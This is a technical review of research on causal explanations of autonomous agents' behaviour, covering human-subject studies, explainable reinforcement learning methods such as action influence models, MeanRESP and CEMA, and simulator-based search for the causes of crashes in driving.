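The study recruited 590 people to play an imaginary game show with a teammate. A blue switch turns on 80% of the time and an orange switch 20% of the time. In some versions both switches have to be on to score a point, and in others one is enough. The point is either a gain the team wants or a loss it wants to avoid. Before the next round, the teammate can act on one switch, in a way that depends on the version: set it outright, shift its chance by 20 percentage points in the helpful direction, or fix its chance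 at 90% (or at 10% if the aim is to avoid a loss). These options make 12 conditions. Each participant saw both scoring rules but only one kind of point and one kind of action.

Participants first chose which switch they would act on. They then watched a round in which both switches came on and the team scored. The teammate, who knew the rule but not which switch was unreliable, asked why the team had scored. Participants could cite the blue switch turning on, cite the orange switch turning on, or say that both explanations were equally good.

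The table gives the chance of a good result in the next round if the teammate acts on the orange switch, followed by the chance if the teammate acts on the blue one:

| Aim and rule | Set the switch | Shift its chance by 20 points | Fix its chance at 90% or 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win a point, both switches needed | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.32 / 0.20 | 0.72 / 0.18 |
| Avoid a loss, both switches needed | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
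| Win a point, either switch enough | 1 / 1 | 0.88 / 1 | 0.98 / 0.92 |
| Avoid a loss, either switch enough | 0.20 / 0.80 | 0.20 / 0.32 | 0.18 / 0.72 |

The top left cell shows why the rare switch is the better one to mention when a win requires both. If the teammate turns on the orange switch, the team wins whenever the blue one comes on by itself, which happens 80% of the time. If the teammate turns on the blue switch instead, the team wins only when the orange one comes on by itself, which happens 20% of the time.

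The two middle rows add to earlier work. When the aim is to avoid a loss and a loss requires both switches, lowering the orange switch's chance by 20 percentage points brings it to zero and rules out a loss, so orange is the better target. But setting a switch's chance to 10% barely changes orange and greatly changes blue, so blue is the better target. Someone who simply mentioned the rare cause whenever both were needed would give the same answer in both cases.

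To predict the answers, Kirfel and colleagues used a model in which a speaker weighs relevance against accuracy:

P(answer) ∝ exp(β × [λ × relevance + (1 − λ) × accuracy])

Relevance is the expected result if the teammate acts on the switch the speaker names. Accuracy is 1 for "equally good", since both switches were on, and 0 for naming only one switch. The number λ sets the weight on relevance, and β sets how reliably speakers choose the best answer. The best-fitting values were λ = 0.84 and β = 3.51. In the top left condition, the bracket comes to 0.67 for orange, 0.17 for blue and 0.58 for "equally good", so the model predicts that 53% of people will say orange, 9% blue and 38% "equally good".

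| Speaker model | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.47 |
| Relevance only | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.81 |

Participants chose "equally good" more often when explaining than when deciding what to do themselves, so they did not treat explanations as just advice. In one condition, people mostly chose to act on the blue switch but were most likely to call the two explanations equally good.

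The combined model has one more free parameter than either rival, which gives it some advantage, though the gap is large. A more serious concern is that participants had just worked out the best action themselves, which may have made them focus on usefulness. They also knew exactly what the teammate wanted and could do, whereas an explanation program that serves an operator, an engineer and an investigator would seldom have as much information about them.

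### Useful answers that mislead

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, turn the same idea into a general theory. They begin with a listener who takes "it happened because of X" to mean that X was an actual cause, and rules out every possibility in which it was not. A speaker anticipates this and scores each answer by how good an action it will lead the listener to take, minus the effort of saying and understanding it, then picks the answer with the highest score. A more sophisticated listener also considers why the speaker chose that answer over others. An explanation is good to the extent that it improves the result this listener can expect.

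In *Toward a Formal Pragmatics of Explanation*, Harding and colleagues use the theory to criticise Halpern and Pearl, whose definition requires an explanation to be minimal and to mention something the recipient did not know. In one example, Bob is late to meet Charlie, whose birthday he also forgot last week. Bob asks Alice why Charlie is cross, and she replies, "Because you were late." Bob already knew that his lateness was a cause, but he learns that he needn't apologise for forgetting the birthday, because Alice would have mentioned it if it had mattered. Harding and colleagues also object that a statement can get a perfect score on Halpern and Pearl's measure of goodness while being very unlikely to be true, because the measure assumes that the statement is true.

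The theory also reproduces the pattern of rare and common causes. If a speaker doesn't know what the listener plans to do, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome in general. If the robot halts only when both obstacles are present, adding or removing a person changes the outcome whenever the door is closed, which is 40% of the time. Opening or closing the door changes it only when a person is there, which is 10% of the time, so the person is the better cause to mention. If either obstacle is enough to halt the robot, the figures are 60% for the person and 90% for the door, so the door is the better cause to mention.

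Because of this, listeners can infer from the cited cause how the causes combined. An operator who hears that a person, a rarely seen obstacle, caused the halt may infer that the robot would not have halted without both obstacles. If the display reports whichever sensor fired first, that inference has no basis, even though the message is true.

Other true answers can mislead in the same way. In an example that Harding and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "Because it is scarlet" is true, but a listener will probably conclude that the pigeon would not peck at other reds. Suppose the listener wants to buy targets and at first considers four possibilities equally likely: that the pigeon pecks only at scarlet, at scarlet and crimson, at scarlet and blue, or at all three. A guess would be right a quarter of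 the time, but after this answer the listener buys only scarlet targets, which is certain to be wrong. The listener's chance of being right falls from 0.25 to 0, so the explanation has a goodness of −0.25 and is worse than no explanation.

In the pigeon case the misleading answer is also unhelpful, so it rightly scores badly under the theory. But a speaker who follows the theory may still give a misleading answer if the full one takes too much effort. Suppose that two flatmates, Charlie and Dana, have both been drinking Bob's milk, and Bob wants to know whom to confront. If naming both is too much trouble for Alice, she will name only one. Bob will then think the other flatmate is more likely than not innocent, and confront only the one she named. With the payoffs that Harding and colleagues assign, he would have done better with no answer, because he would have confronted both flatmates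 if he had thought it equally likely that Charlie, Dana or both were guilty.

The delivery robot is a harder test because the misleading answer is the useful one. A person is in the path of the original robot and the door is closed, so the door is not a cause of the halt. The operator knows the robot's rules and knows that people in this corridor soon move on, but has no camera. The three contexts that end in a halt seem equally likely. The operator gains 1 if the robot gets moving and loses 0.7 by walking over to open the door.

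If the display shows the true answer, "because a person was there", the operator thinks the door is at least as likely to be open as closed, so the walk is not worth it and the robot stays where it is. If the display shows the false answer, "because the door was closed", the operator opens the door and gains 0.3, so the false answer is more useful than the true one.

Harding and colleagues could reply that the false answer isn't an explanation, since they require an explanation to cite an actual cause. But neither their measure of goodness nor their formula for the speaker's choice penalises a falsehood that leads to a good action. Kirfel and colleagues' model has a separate term for accuracy, but enough relevance can outweigh it. For a display that an accident investigator may later rely on, it would be safer to use relevance only to choose among true answers. In this case, a true and useful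 message would be "A person triggered the guard, and the door ahead is also closed."

### Instructions that help people find their way

Kirfel and colleagues recorded which answers speakers chose, but not whether those answers helped listeners. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, 2026) directly measured whether explanations helped listeners, but they studied explanations of how to get somewhere, not of why something happened.

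Fifty people each looked at 24 maps of a maze-like dungeon and wrote a message for each one to guide a partner to a hidden treasure, producing 1,200 explanations. The partner would see only the area nearby. A language model translated each message into a rough program of moves to make and places to head for, and a simulated agent tried to follow it. A message scored higher the more often the agent reached the treasure, and lower the longer the agent's path was and the more often it had to return to the message for a new plan.

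The researchers then picked a good, a medium and a bad explanation for each map by this score, and tested them on other people:

- 50 people who could see the whole map rated the explanations. They considered the good ones more helpful than the medium ones, and the medium ones more helpful than the bad ones.
- 50 people searched for the treasure with no explanation, and 150 searched with one. Having an explanation shortened the path by about 7.7 steps on average, and each step up in quality shortened it by about another 3.7.

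One bad message read, "Proceed as best you can to the top right of the map." A good one for the same map gave turns and landmarks, such as walls and wooden boxes. People took shorter paths when messages described what to do than when they only described where the treasure was (25 steps against 34). On hard maps, ratings fell least for messages that included both turns and landmarks, perhaps because a landmark helps someone who has taken a wrong turn. Length alone hardly predicted how helpful people found a message.

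Fifteen explanations that people rated highly did not work well for the simulated agent, while 19 that worked for the agent got lower ratings from people. The 15 were on average twice as long as the 19 and more often counted out steps. A developer who uses a language model to test explanations before showing them to operators could therefore reject some that people like and approve some that people find too brief.

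The experiments support judging an explanation's usefulness by what people manage to do with it. They do not establish that naming the right cause of a past event has the same benefit, because people received messages about where to go and did not have to reason about causes.

### Purposes behind a driverless car's actions

People often answer "why?" with a goal, for example that someone went to the fridge to get a beer. They talk about machines in much the same way. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Droop and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether people also prefer such answers about driverless cars.

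The researchers made 14 short animated videos of traffic seen from above, such as a car turning a corner and stopping for pedestrians who had been hidden by a building. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven videos and wrote four responses to each. They described what the blue car did, and explained why it took these actions over different ones to reach its goal (a teleological prompt, about purposes), how the situation influenced it (a mechanistic prompt), and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (a counterfactual prompt). Half the participants read that the blue car was self-driving, and the other half only that it was a car.

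In the second study, 382 other people each rated 13 of these explanations for one video. They judged how much each explanation referred to the car's goals, other road users, and the road layout or traffic laws. They also judged whether it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and whether it helped them decide when to trust the car. Without the plain descriptions, there were 986 explanations with five to seven ratings each.

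The more an explanation seemed to refer to the car's goals, desires or intentions, the better people rated it. This was the best predictor of both quality and trust, ahead of references to other road users or to the road. It held even for explanations that people wrote in response to the mechanistic and counterfactual prompts. People also mentioned purposes without being asked to, and 38% of the plain descriptions contained phrases such as "waited to" or "in order to".

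The prompts themselves made less difference. Raters judged explanations written for the teleological and mechanistic prompts about equally good, and both slightly better than those written for the counterfactual prompt. Because of this, and because 73% of the rated explanations mixed at least two kinds of content, the study does not show that people prefer purposes instead of mechanisms. The counterfactual prompt was also at a disadvantage because it asked for changes to the scene rather than an explanation of what the car did. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Celar and Byrne in which people preferred counterfactual explanations of a simple program that judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit.

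Whether the writers thought the car was self-driving made no detectable difference to the ratings or to how much purpose raters saw in the explanations. This suggests people readily describe a machine's behaviour in terms of goals. The result is weaker evidence about which explanations people like to hear, because the raters' questions always called the car self-driving.

Gyevnar and colleagues measured only opinions and leave open whether explanations that mention goals help anyone predict what a car will do. They also warn that such explanations could make a car seem more human than it is, or draw attention away from its makers after an accident.

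### Is a purpose a cause?

Gyevnar and colleagues argue that explanations in terms of goals are implicitly causal. A car stops for pedestrians because it has computed that driving on would have worse consequences. They also point out that goals are robust causes. If the usual road is closed, someone who intends to drive home will take another road and still get there.

The argument works for a car that actually compares consequences. Its software represents the goal, for example as a penalty for hitting people, and an engineer can change that penalty. If the car would have driven on with the penalty removed and everything else unchanged, the penalty was a but-for cause of the stop. "To avoid hitting the pedestrians" is then a faithful explanation that can be tested like any other.

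Explaining behaviour by a goal does not work for the delivery robot, because none of its equations contains a goal that anyone could change. The engineer who wrote the guard wanted to avoid collisions, and attributing that wish to the robot would be misleading. For an agent controlled by a trained neural network, it may be unclear whether anything inside corresponds to the goal that observers see in its behaviour, so an explanation that mentions a goal is a hypothesis that needs testing.

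A counterfactual about an action's consequences can make a purpose seem better supported than it is. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest expressing a car's reason for stopping as "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians". But that would be equally true if the brakes had jammed just before the crossing. The statement describes what stopping achieved, but it explains why the car stopped only if the car's software took that consequence into account.

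Even a genuine goal may be the wrong cause to mention. When three Waymo taxis drove into a closed stretch of Route 101, they were presumably trying to take the most suitable route to their destinations. Because they have that goal on every trip, it doesn't correlate with the failure, just as the presence of oxygen doesn't correlate with forest fires. The goal could explain why the cars were on the freeway at all, but an engineer who wants to know why they entered this closure when other cars avoid such places needs to know what was different.

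## How are causal explanations generated for agents that plan and learn?

The delivery robot is easy to explain because its three equations are also its program. Most agents have nothing so convenient. A planning agent chooses by comparing possible futures, and a learning agent picks up its behaviour from experience. To explain what such an agent did, a program needs a causal model or a substitute for one, and the main designs differ in where they get it:

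| Source of the causal model | What someone must know or have |
|---|---|
| A graph drawn by hand, with equations learned from data | Which variables affect which, and a record of the agent's experience |
| The agent's own decision problem | Its possible states, actions, probabilities and rewards |
| Simulated alternative histories | A simulator that predicts how everyone in the scene will behave |
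| A language model's questions to a simulator | A simulator, and a language model that can use it |
| The agent's explicit beliefs and goals | A program written in terms of beliefs and goals |

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) divides explanation into four steps: a program must establish what the user is asking (including the foil), find the causes, choose which ones to mention and put them into words. Most of the systems below concentrate on finding the causes. They receive the question in a fixed format and word the answer with templates or simple grammar rules.

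### A hand-drawn graph with learned equations

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. A "model-free" agent learns its policy without learning how its environment works, so it contains no causal model for a program to read.

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, supplied such agents with what they called action influence models. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and armies and try to destroy each other's. It has four actions and nine variables. The method works as follows:

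1. A person draws a graph of which variables affect which, and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect. For example, the number of workers affects the number of supply depots when the agent builds a depot.
2. While the agent trains, a program fits equations for these effects to the agent's recorded experience.
3. When a user asks about an action, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards.

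The answer to a "why" question includes only the first and last links of this chain. For a "why not" question, the program also follows the chain from the action the user had in mind, uses the equations to estimate the values along it, and looks for differences between the two chains.

In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The program compares the one depot that exists with the three it estimates would be best. It then answers that building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. But in the same graph, barracks also lead to destroyed units and buildings, by increasing the number of soldiers. The stated goal therefore doesn't explain why the agent chose a depot over barracks, just as being hot doesn't explain why Elizabeth opened the door rather than turning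 on the air conditioning. The answer would have been more informative if it had compared the one existing depot with the optimal three, but the template leaves out both numbers.

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and those who received explanations could ask "why" and "why not" questions about its actions. They then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one.

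| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with a more detailed graph | 10.20 |

Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned very little about the agent. People given the causal explanations scored significantly higher than those in either of the first two conditions, but people given the more detailed version did not. People also found the causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the lists of relevant variables.

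The explanations had no significant effect on trust. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need longer interaction, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If the agent was not trustworthy, the result does not count against the explanations, because a good explanation of a poor player should not make people trust the player.

### Reasons for an action and reasons for choosing it

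The equations in an action influence model describe how actions change the game, not how the agent chooses between them. The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the model's explanations show why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. An agent that built a depot every two minutes regardless of need would get the same explanation as one that built one in response to a shortage.

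One way to check whether a model captures an agent's choices is to use it to predict them. With the equations, the program compares the predicted value of each variable with its current value and picks the action linked to the largest difference. The follow-up instead trained a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, directly on records of what the agent did in each situation. The table gives the share of actions that each method predicted correctly, using the best of three ways of fitting the equations:

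| Environment | Equations | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Driving a car up a hill | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Landing a spacecraft | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Walking on two legs | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

The tree did better in all six. The equations came close in StarCraft II, the game used in the study with 120 people, but were much less reliable in most of the others. The study's encouraging results may therefore not carry over to agents in environments with a less obvious causal structure.

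The new explanations combine tests from the tree with the hand-drawn graph. They also name a later action that the current one makes possible, for example that the agent trains soldiers so that it can attack. The idea came from 30 people who together wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour and often referred to its future actions. A neural network trained on sequences of the agent's actions predicts which later action to mention.

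Ninety people then tried three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. In a building task they shared with the agent, participants chose correctly 81% of the time with the new explanations, 50% with the earlier causal ones and 46% with none. In the other two scenarios, the new explanations worked better than none but not significantly better than the earlier ones. Only the building task asked people what *they* should do next, rather than what the agent would do, which may be why hearing about a later step helped so much there.

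These explanations can be false in two ways. First, the tree only imitates the agent. Its action differed from that of the spacecraft's policy in more than a quarter of cases, and even when the actions match, the agent may have acted for a different reason than the tree suggests. Second, the method removes any variable from the explanation that is not on the graph's path from the action to the reward. Suppose a coffee-delivery robot fetches an umbrella because it is raining. The method would remove the rain from the explanation because fetching an umbrella does not affect the weather.

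### The agent's own calculation as a causal model

If an agent plans its actions explicitly, nobody needs to draw a separate graph. Nashed and colleagues study agents that use a Markov decision process, a standard description of a decision problem. It lists the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such step. A planner then works out how much each state is worth:

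V(s) = max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>s′</sub> T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here V(s) is the value of state s, T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, R is the reward for that step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent takes the action with the highest expected value.

Nashed and colleagues treat this calculation as a structural causal model, with the agent's action as the outcome. A program can then intervene on any quantity in it, solve the equations again and see whether the action changes. The user can choose between four kinds of cause:

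- State factors are features of the agent's current situation, such as its position.
- Rewards are what the agent gains or loses by reaching a state.
- Transitions are the probabilities that actions have particular results.
- Future states are situations that contribute heavily to the value of the action.

Explanations based on state factors show what the agent would have done in another situation with the same policy. Explanations based on rewards and transitions show what it would have decided if its objectives or how its world works had been different. The earlier methods reviewed mostly handle only one of these factors.

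In one of their examples, a robot at a junction can go left or right. If it goes left, it has a 60% chance of heading for a goal worth −50 and a 40% chance of heading for one worth 80. If it goes right, it has a 99% chance of heading for a goal worth −40 and a 1% chance of heading for one worth 100. Ignoring the small penalty for each step, the expected value of going left is 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 80 = 2, and that of going right is 0.99 × (−40) + 0.01 × 100 = −38.6, so the robot goes left.

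Rewards in the example can range from −100 to 100, so a program can test each one by moving it to whichever extreme favours going right:

| Reward | Changed to | Left | Right | Does the robot change direction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, on the left | −100 | −70 | −38.6 | Yes |
| −50, on the left | −100 | −28 | −38.6 | No |
| −40, on the right | 100 | 2 | 100 | Yes |
| 100, on the right | Already at the limit | 2 | −38.6 | No |

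Nashed and colleagues report the same two causes. In a variant, the robot earns 2 points each time it is repaired, instead of losing 1. It still goes left, but now the only cause is the low reward on the right. The 80-point goal is no longer a cause because the robot plans to stay at a service point and be repaired forever instead of reaching the goal. An overseer who saw only the left turn would have no reason to suspect this, but the missing cause could alert an engineer to a badly designed reward.

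### Scoring causes and saving time

To decide what counts as a cause, Nashed and colleagues use the 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition and leave out the stricter 2015 version. Their algorithm, MeanRESP, gives each candidate a score in four steps:

1. Pick a candidate variable and some number of other variables, starting with none.
2. Change the other variables, and check that the agent still takes the same action while the candidate keeps its actual value.
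3. Change the candidate as well, and count how often the action changes.
4. Average the results and divide by one plus the number of other variables changed.

The division follows Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. If no other variable has to change, the score is the share of the candidate's possible values that would have led to a different action. In the junction example, the low reward on the right scores 0.55 and the 80-point goal scores 0.30.

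The number of combinations to check grows exponentially, so large problems need shortcuts. A program can ignore the distant future or limit how many other variables it changes at once. It can also vary one general rule, such as the chance that the robot's wheels slip, instead of thousands of separate probabilities. Or it can test a random sample of combinations. Any cause found by sampling is a cause in the model, but sampling can miss causes. Nashed and colleagues show that the chance of missing a cause with score ρ after n independent samples is at most (1 − ρ)<sup>n</sup>. With 100 samples, this limit is about 0.6% for a score of 0.05 but 37% for a score of 0.01, so small samples are more likely to miss minor causes than major ones.

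The choice of definition also affects which factors are identified as most important. In four test environments, the researchers compared the top factors under the two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition and under Shapley values, a popular way of dividing credit for a model's output among its inputs. The lists differed by roughly 10–20% on average.

This design requires access to the decision problem that the agent actually uses. If a neural network has learned the policy instead, a program can still vary the network's inputs, but it cannot access the rewards and probabilities behind the network's choices. An explanation can also mislead because the model lets each state factor change independently. For example, a program might shorten the distance to the car ahead without changing the time to collision, which could not happen on a road. Beckers criticised this independence assumption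 in loan decisions, and it makes the explanations a less safe guide to action.

The method also cannot explain the result of an action. It can show why a robot chose to go left at the junction, but not why that action led to the outcome with a 60% probability rather than the one with a 40% probability.

### Which of these explanations people prefer

Nashed and colleagues ran two online studies using short clips of a simulated car on a motorway. In the first, 189 people watched three clips and ranked seven explanations of each clip by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four of the explanations came from the new method, one for each kind of cause, and three from older methods that use rules of thumb.

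For state factors, rewards and transitions, people preferred the causal explanation to the older method's. In one case, the older method's explanation for a move to the right was only that the car had been in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty.

In the full ranking, causal explanations based on state factors and future states came first, but the older method's explanations based on state factors came next, ahead of causal explanations based on rewards and transitions. So the kind of information mattered at least as much as whether a causal analysis had selected it. Participants gave their opinions of how helpful the explanations were, but nobody measured whether the explanations helped.

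In the second study, the researchers told some of the 199 participants to imagine being a passenger with no control, and the others to imagine being a driver who could take over. Each person rated how explanations of eight clips affected trust and understanding, and whether an explanation was needed. Passengers and drivers differed significantly only in their ratings of explanations that cited future states.

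The drivers also reported whether they would take over after reading each explanation. They were least inclined to do so after explanations that cited state factors, and most inclined after those that cited rewards. Reducing drivers' inclination to take over would be good only if the car was driving safely, and the study did not vary how safely it drove.

### Rewinding the scene

A car in traffic is harder to model, because each driver reacts to the others and the set of relevant vehicles keeps changing. In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2024) present CEMA, a program that needs only a simulator that can continue a scene in many plausible ways, rather than an explicit causal graph. CEMA ranks causes by applying Quillien and Lucas's counterfactual effect size model to these continuations.

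When a passenger asks about something the car did, CEMA:

1. Rewinds the scene to a moment before the action.
2. Simulates 100 ways in which it could have continued, drawing the other drivers' goals and routes from the car's own predictions.
3. Records whether the car took the same action in each simulation, and what rewards it received, such as a shorter journey or no collision.
4. Ranks the reasons.

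CEMA ranks purposes and mechanisms separately. For purposes, it takes the average of each reward in simulations with the action, subtracts the average in simulations without it, and ranks the largest difference first. For mechanisms, it fits a logistic regression model that predicts from the vehicles' movements whether the car will take the action, and ranks the movements with the largest weights first. CEMA rewinds further for mechanisms, to the start of the car's previous action, so that the events leading up to the decision can also vary.

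Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on four traffic scenes. The causes it found agreed with expert explanations from the developers of the car's planning software. Two of those developers also worked on CEMA, so their explanations were a well-informed standard but not an independent one. In an enlarged scene with 20 vehicles and 180 features, CEMA still found the same main causes, usually with far fewer than 100 simulations.

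To compare CEMA's explanations with human ones, the researchers asked 54 people to describe and explain what the car did. In a second survey, 200 people rated explanations drawn at random from a pool with five by CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones for each scene. On a five-point scale, the human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, which could easily be chance. Among people who did not know which explanations were CEMA's, the gap was 0.22 points and statistically significant. The human writers were not driving experts, so CEMA matched good explanations by ordinary people rather than the best available.

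Half of these participants answered questions about trust before they saw any explanations, and half afterwards. Trust was slightly higher in the second group, by 0.11 points, but that group had read human explanations as well as CEMA's, so it is impossible to tell which kind raised trust. People who liked CEMA's explanations also trusted driverless cars more, but enthusiasm for such cars could explain both.

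### One lane change, two answers

In one of CEMA's test scenes, another vehicle cuts in front of the driverless car and slows down, and the car moves to the left lane. When the passenger asks why, CEMA answers that the car will reach its goal sooner. When asked why changing lanes is faster, CEMA says that the other vehicle will be slower. In response to a further question, it says that the other vehicle will brake and turn right. If the other vehicle had not cut in, the car would have gone straight on.

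Nashed and colleagues did not test their method on this scene, but a few invented numbers show what it would produce. Suppose the car's planner gives the vehicle ahead an 80% chance of turning right. If it turns, staying behind it costs 6 seconds, and otherwise staying costs nothing. Changing lanes always costs 2 seconds. The expected delay is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 seconds for staying and 2 for changing, so the car changes lanes. The method could then offer several answers:

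- State factors: the vehicle ahead was slowing down and the left lane was clear.
- Transitions: the vehicle ahead was likely to turn. If the chance had been below one in three, the car would have stayed behind it.
- Rewards: changing lanes cost little time. If it had cost more than 4.8 seconds, the car would have stayed.

Both methods attribute the lane change to the slowing vehicle. Only the second method's explanations can include the fact that the left lane was clear, because CEMA's features describe how vehicles move and none represents an empty lane. The second method also gives thresholds, which an engineer could use to make the car change lanes less often. CEMA's answers suit a passenger better, since they start with a purpose and describe what the other driver is about to do.

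CEMA's answers are also more prone to error, because it looks for patterns across simulations instead of changing one factor at a time. If the vehicle ahead brakes in exactly the simulations where it turns right, no statistical model can separate the effects of braking and turning.

The comparison of rewards can also mislead. If the simulated car chooses its lane without regard to what the other vehicle will do, the average delay is 2 seconds with a lane change and 4.8 without, and CEMA correctly finds that changing lanes saves time. If the car instead changes lanes only in the 80 simulations in which the other vehicle turns, the average delay is 2 seconds with a lane change and zero without. Changing lanes then appears to add 2 seconds of delay, although it saved 4 seconds every time the car did it. This is an example of Pearl's distinction between seeing and doing. CEMA reduces the risk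 by rewinding only to the start of the action when it looks for purposes, which gives the simulated car less chance to react to the other vehicles.

The explanations also depend on the simulator. CEMA's claim that the other vehicle will turn right is the car's prediction, so it can accurately explain why the car changed lanes even if the other vehicle doesn't turn.

### Letting a language model ask the questions

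CEMA's explanations can cite only features that its designers listed. AXIS, a system that Balint Gyevnar and others presented at the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents in 2026, uses a language model to investigate the agent's behaviour. The model queries a simulator about, for example, what would happen if a vehicle stopped or were not there. After several rounds of queries and results, it writes an explanation.

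The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. For four of the models, its explanations improved the accuracy of predictions about the car's goal by 23%. Another language model made these predictions, so although the explanations contain useful information about the goal, a passenger might not be able to extract it. Predictions of the car's next action were about as accurate as with simpler methods.

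AXIS needs no list of causes, but its language model adds a new source of error. The model may misread the simulator's results or fill gaps with common reasons for changing lanes, which could produce a fluent explanation that no simulation supports. A developer could guard against this by checking every causal claim in the answer against the record of questions and results.

In *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions* (2021), Pulkit Verma and Siddharth Srivastava had a program ask an agent what would happen if it carried out particular sequences of instructions in a simulator. From the replies, the program builds a causal model of what the agent can do and under which conditions, without needing access to the agent's code. The method assumes that the agent does not change, that it can observe everything relevant, and that its actions always have the same results,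 so it does not apply to most traffic. The model describes the agent's abilities, so by itself it does not show why the agent used one of them on a given occasion.

### Agents with explicit beliefs and goals

Some agents are easier to explain because their programmers wrote them in terms of beliefs, goals and plans. For the coffee-fetching agent, which is one of these, a program can explain the trip to the kitchen by looking up the goal, plan and beliefs behind it. If the user asks why the agent did not go to the shop, the program checks which condition of the shop plan failed, and might answer that the agent believed it had no money.

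These answers are causal in the strict sense because the agent would choose differently if an engineer gave it the opposite belief and changed nothing else. They also refer to goals, as people favour doing when they explain what a driverless car does, and the agent actually has these goals. However, someone must build the agent this way from the start.

Even a faithful explanation of this kind can mislead a listener about the world. "I stopped because the lane was closed" and "I stopped because I believed the lane was closed" explain the agent's choice equally well if the lane really was closed. If a camera mistook a shadow for a barrier, only the second is true. Templates that drop "I believed" hide this kind of error, which an engineer needs to find. The explanation also omits the source of the belief, so the engineer still has to work that out.

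## How are the failures of a physical autonomous system traced to causes?

A program written in terms of beliefs and goals can report which of them led to an action, but a neural network that steers a car has no such explicit reasons to report. An investigator can still treat the network as a black box and experiment on its surroundings. If a simulator can rerun a crash exactly, the investigator can remove one obstacle, rerun the scene and see whether the car still crashes.

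Elimelech and colleagues turn this idea into a causal model. Their example is a simulated car that scans a track with a laser sensor while a neural network steers it round obstacles to the finish. The car seldom crashes once the network is trained, so a search program first looks for obstacle layouts that make it crash. The model of each crash has one variable per obstacle, which is 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if not, and an outcome variable O, which is 1 if the crash recurs. No equation describes the neural network, so the investigator runs the simulation to find O for any combination of obstacles.

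A sufficient explanation, in their sense, is a set of obstacles that meets two conditions:

1. If these are the only obstacles on the track, the same crash happens.
2. No smaller part of the set is enough.

### Three corrections

The model comes from work on image classifiers, where a program blacks out parts of a picture and checks whether the classifier still gives the same label. Elimelech and colleagues point out that applying this method unchanged to a car would give wrong explanations, and they correct it in three ways.

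The track stays fixed because its shape and width have no neutral value, since a car can drive without obstacles but not without a track. The obstacles' positions are also relative to the track, so changing a bend would move them. The explanation therefore concerns obstacles on this particular track, and an investigator who suspects the bend needs a different model.

An explanation of a car's crash may cite only obstacles that the car observed. A classifier receives a whole image at once, but a car observes its surroundings gradually as it drives. If it crashes early, the obstacles near the finish cannot have contributed. The model should still include them, because the car may reach them in a rerun with an earlier obstacle removed.

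A set of obstacles explains a crash only if the same type of crash still happens when the other obstacles are removed. In one of the paper's examples, the car crashes in a different place after an obstacle is removed, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash. Requiring an identical path would be too strict, since almost any change shifts the car slightly and no explanation would qualify. Elimelech and colleagues treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. The user chooses this grouping, and a different one could produce a different explanation.

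### How many simulations an explanation takes

With n obstacles there are 2<sup>n</sup> combinations to test, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. Elimelech and colleagues therefore use degrees of responsibility, which are higher for obstacles that make a difference with fewer other changes, to decide where to look first:

1. Remove random groups of observed obstacles, one group per simulation.
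2. Among the groups whose removal changed the outcome, keep those that contain no smaller such group. Each obstacle in a group of k gets a score of 1/k, or its highest score if it belongs to several groups.
3. Rank the obstacles by score and test the top one, then the top two and so on, until the crash recurs.
4. Test every subset of that list to find the smallest one that still produces the crash.

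They tried this on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple driving simulator, with eight crashes for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulations, including the random ones in the first step:

| Obstacles | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 random removals | Guided, 200 | Guided, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
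| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

For six obstacles, exhaustive search needs the fewest runs. For 15, the guided search needs about a third as many runs as exhaustive search if it starts with 200 random removals, but more if it starts with 100. With only 100 removals the ranking is poor, so the list that first reproduces the crash has a median of 9.5 obstacles instead of 7.5. Each extra obstacle doubles the number of subsets to test in the last step.

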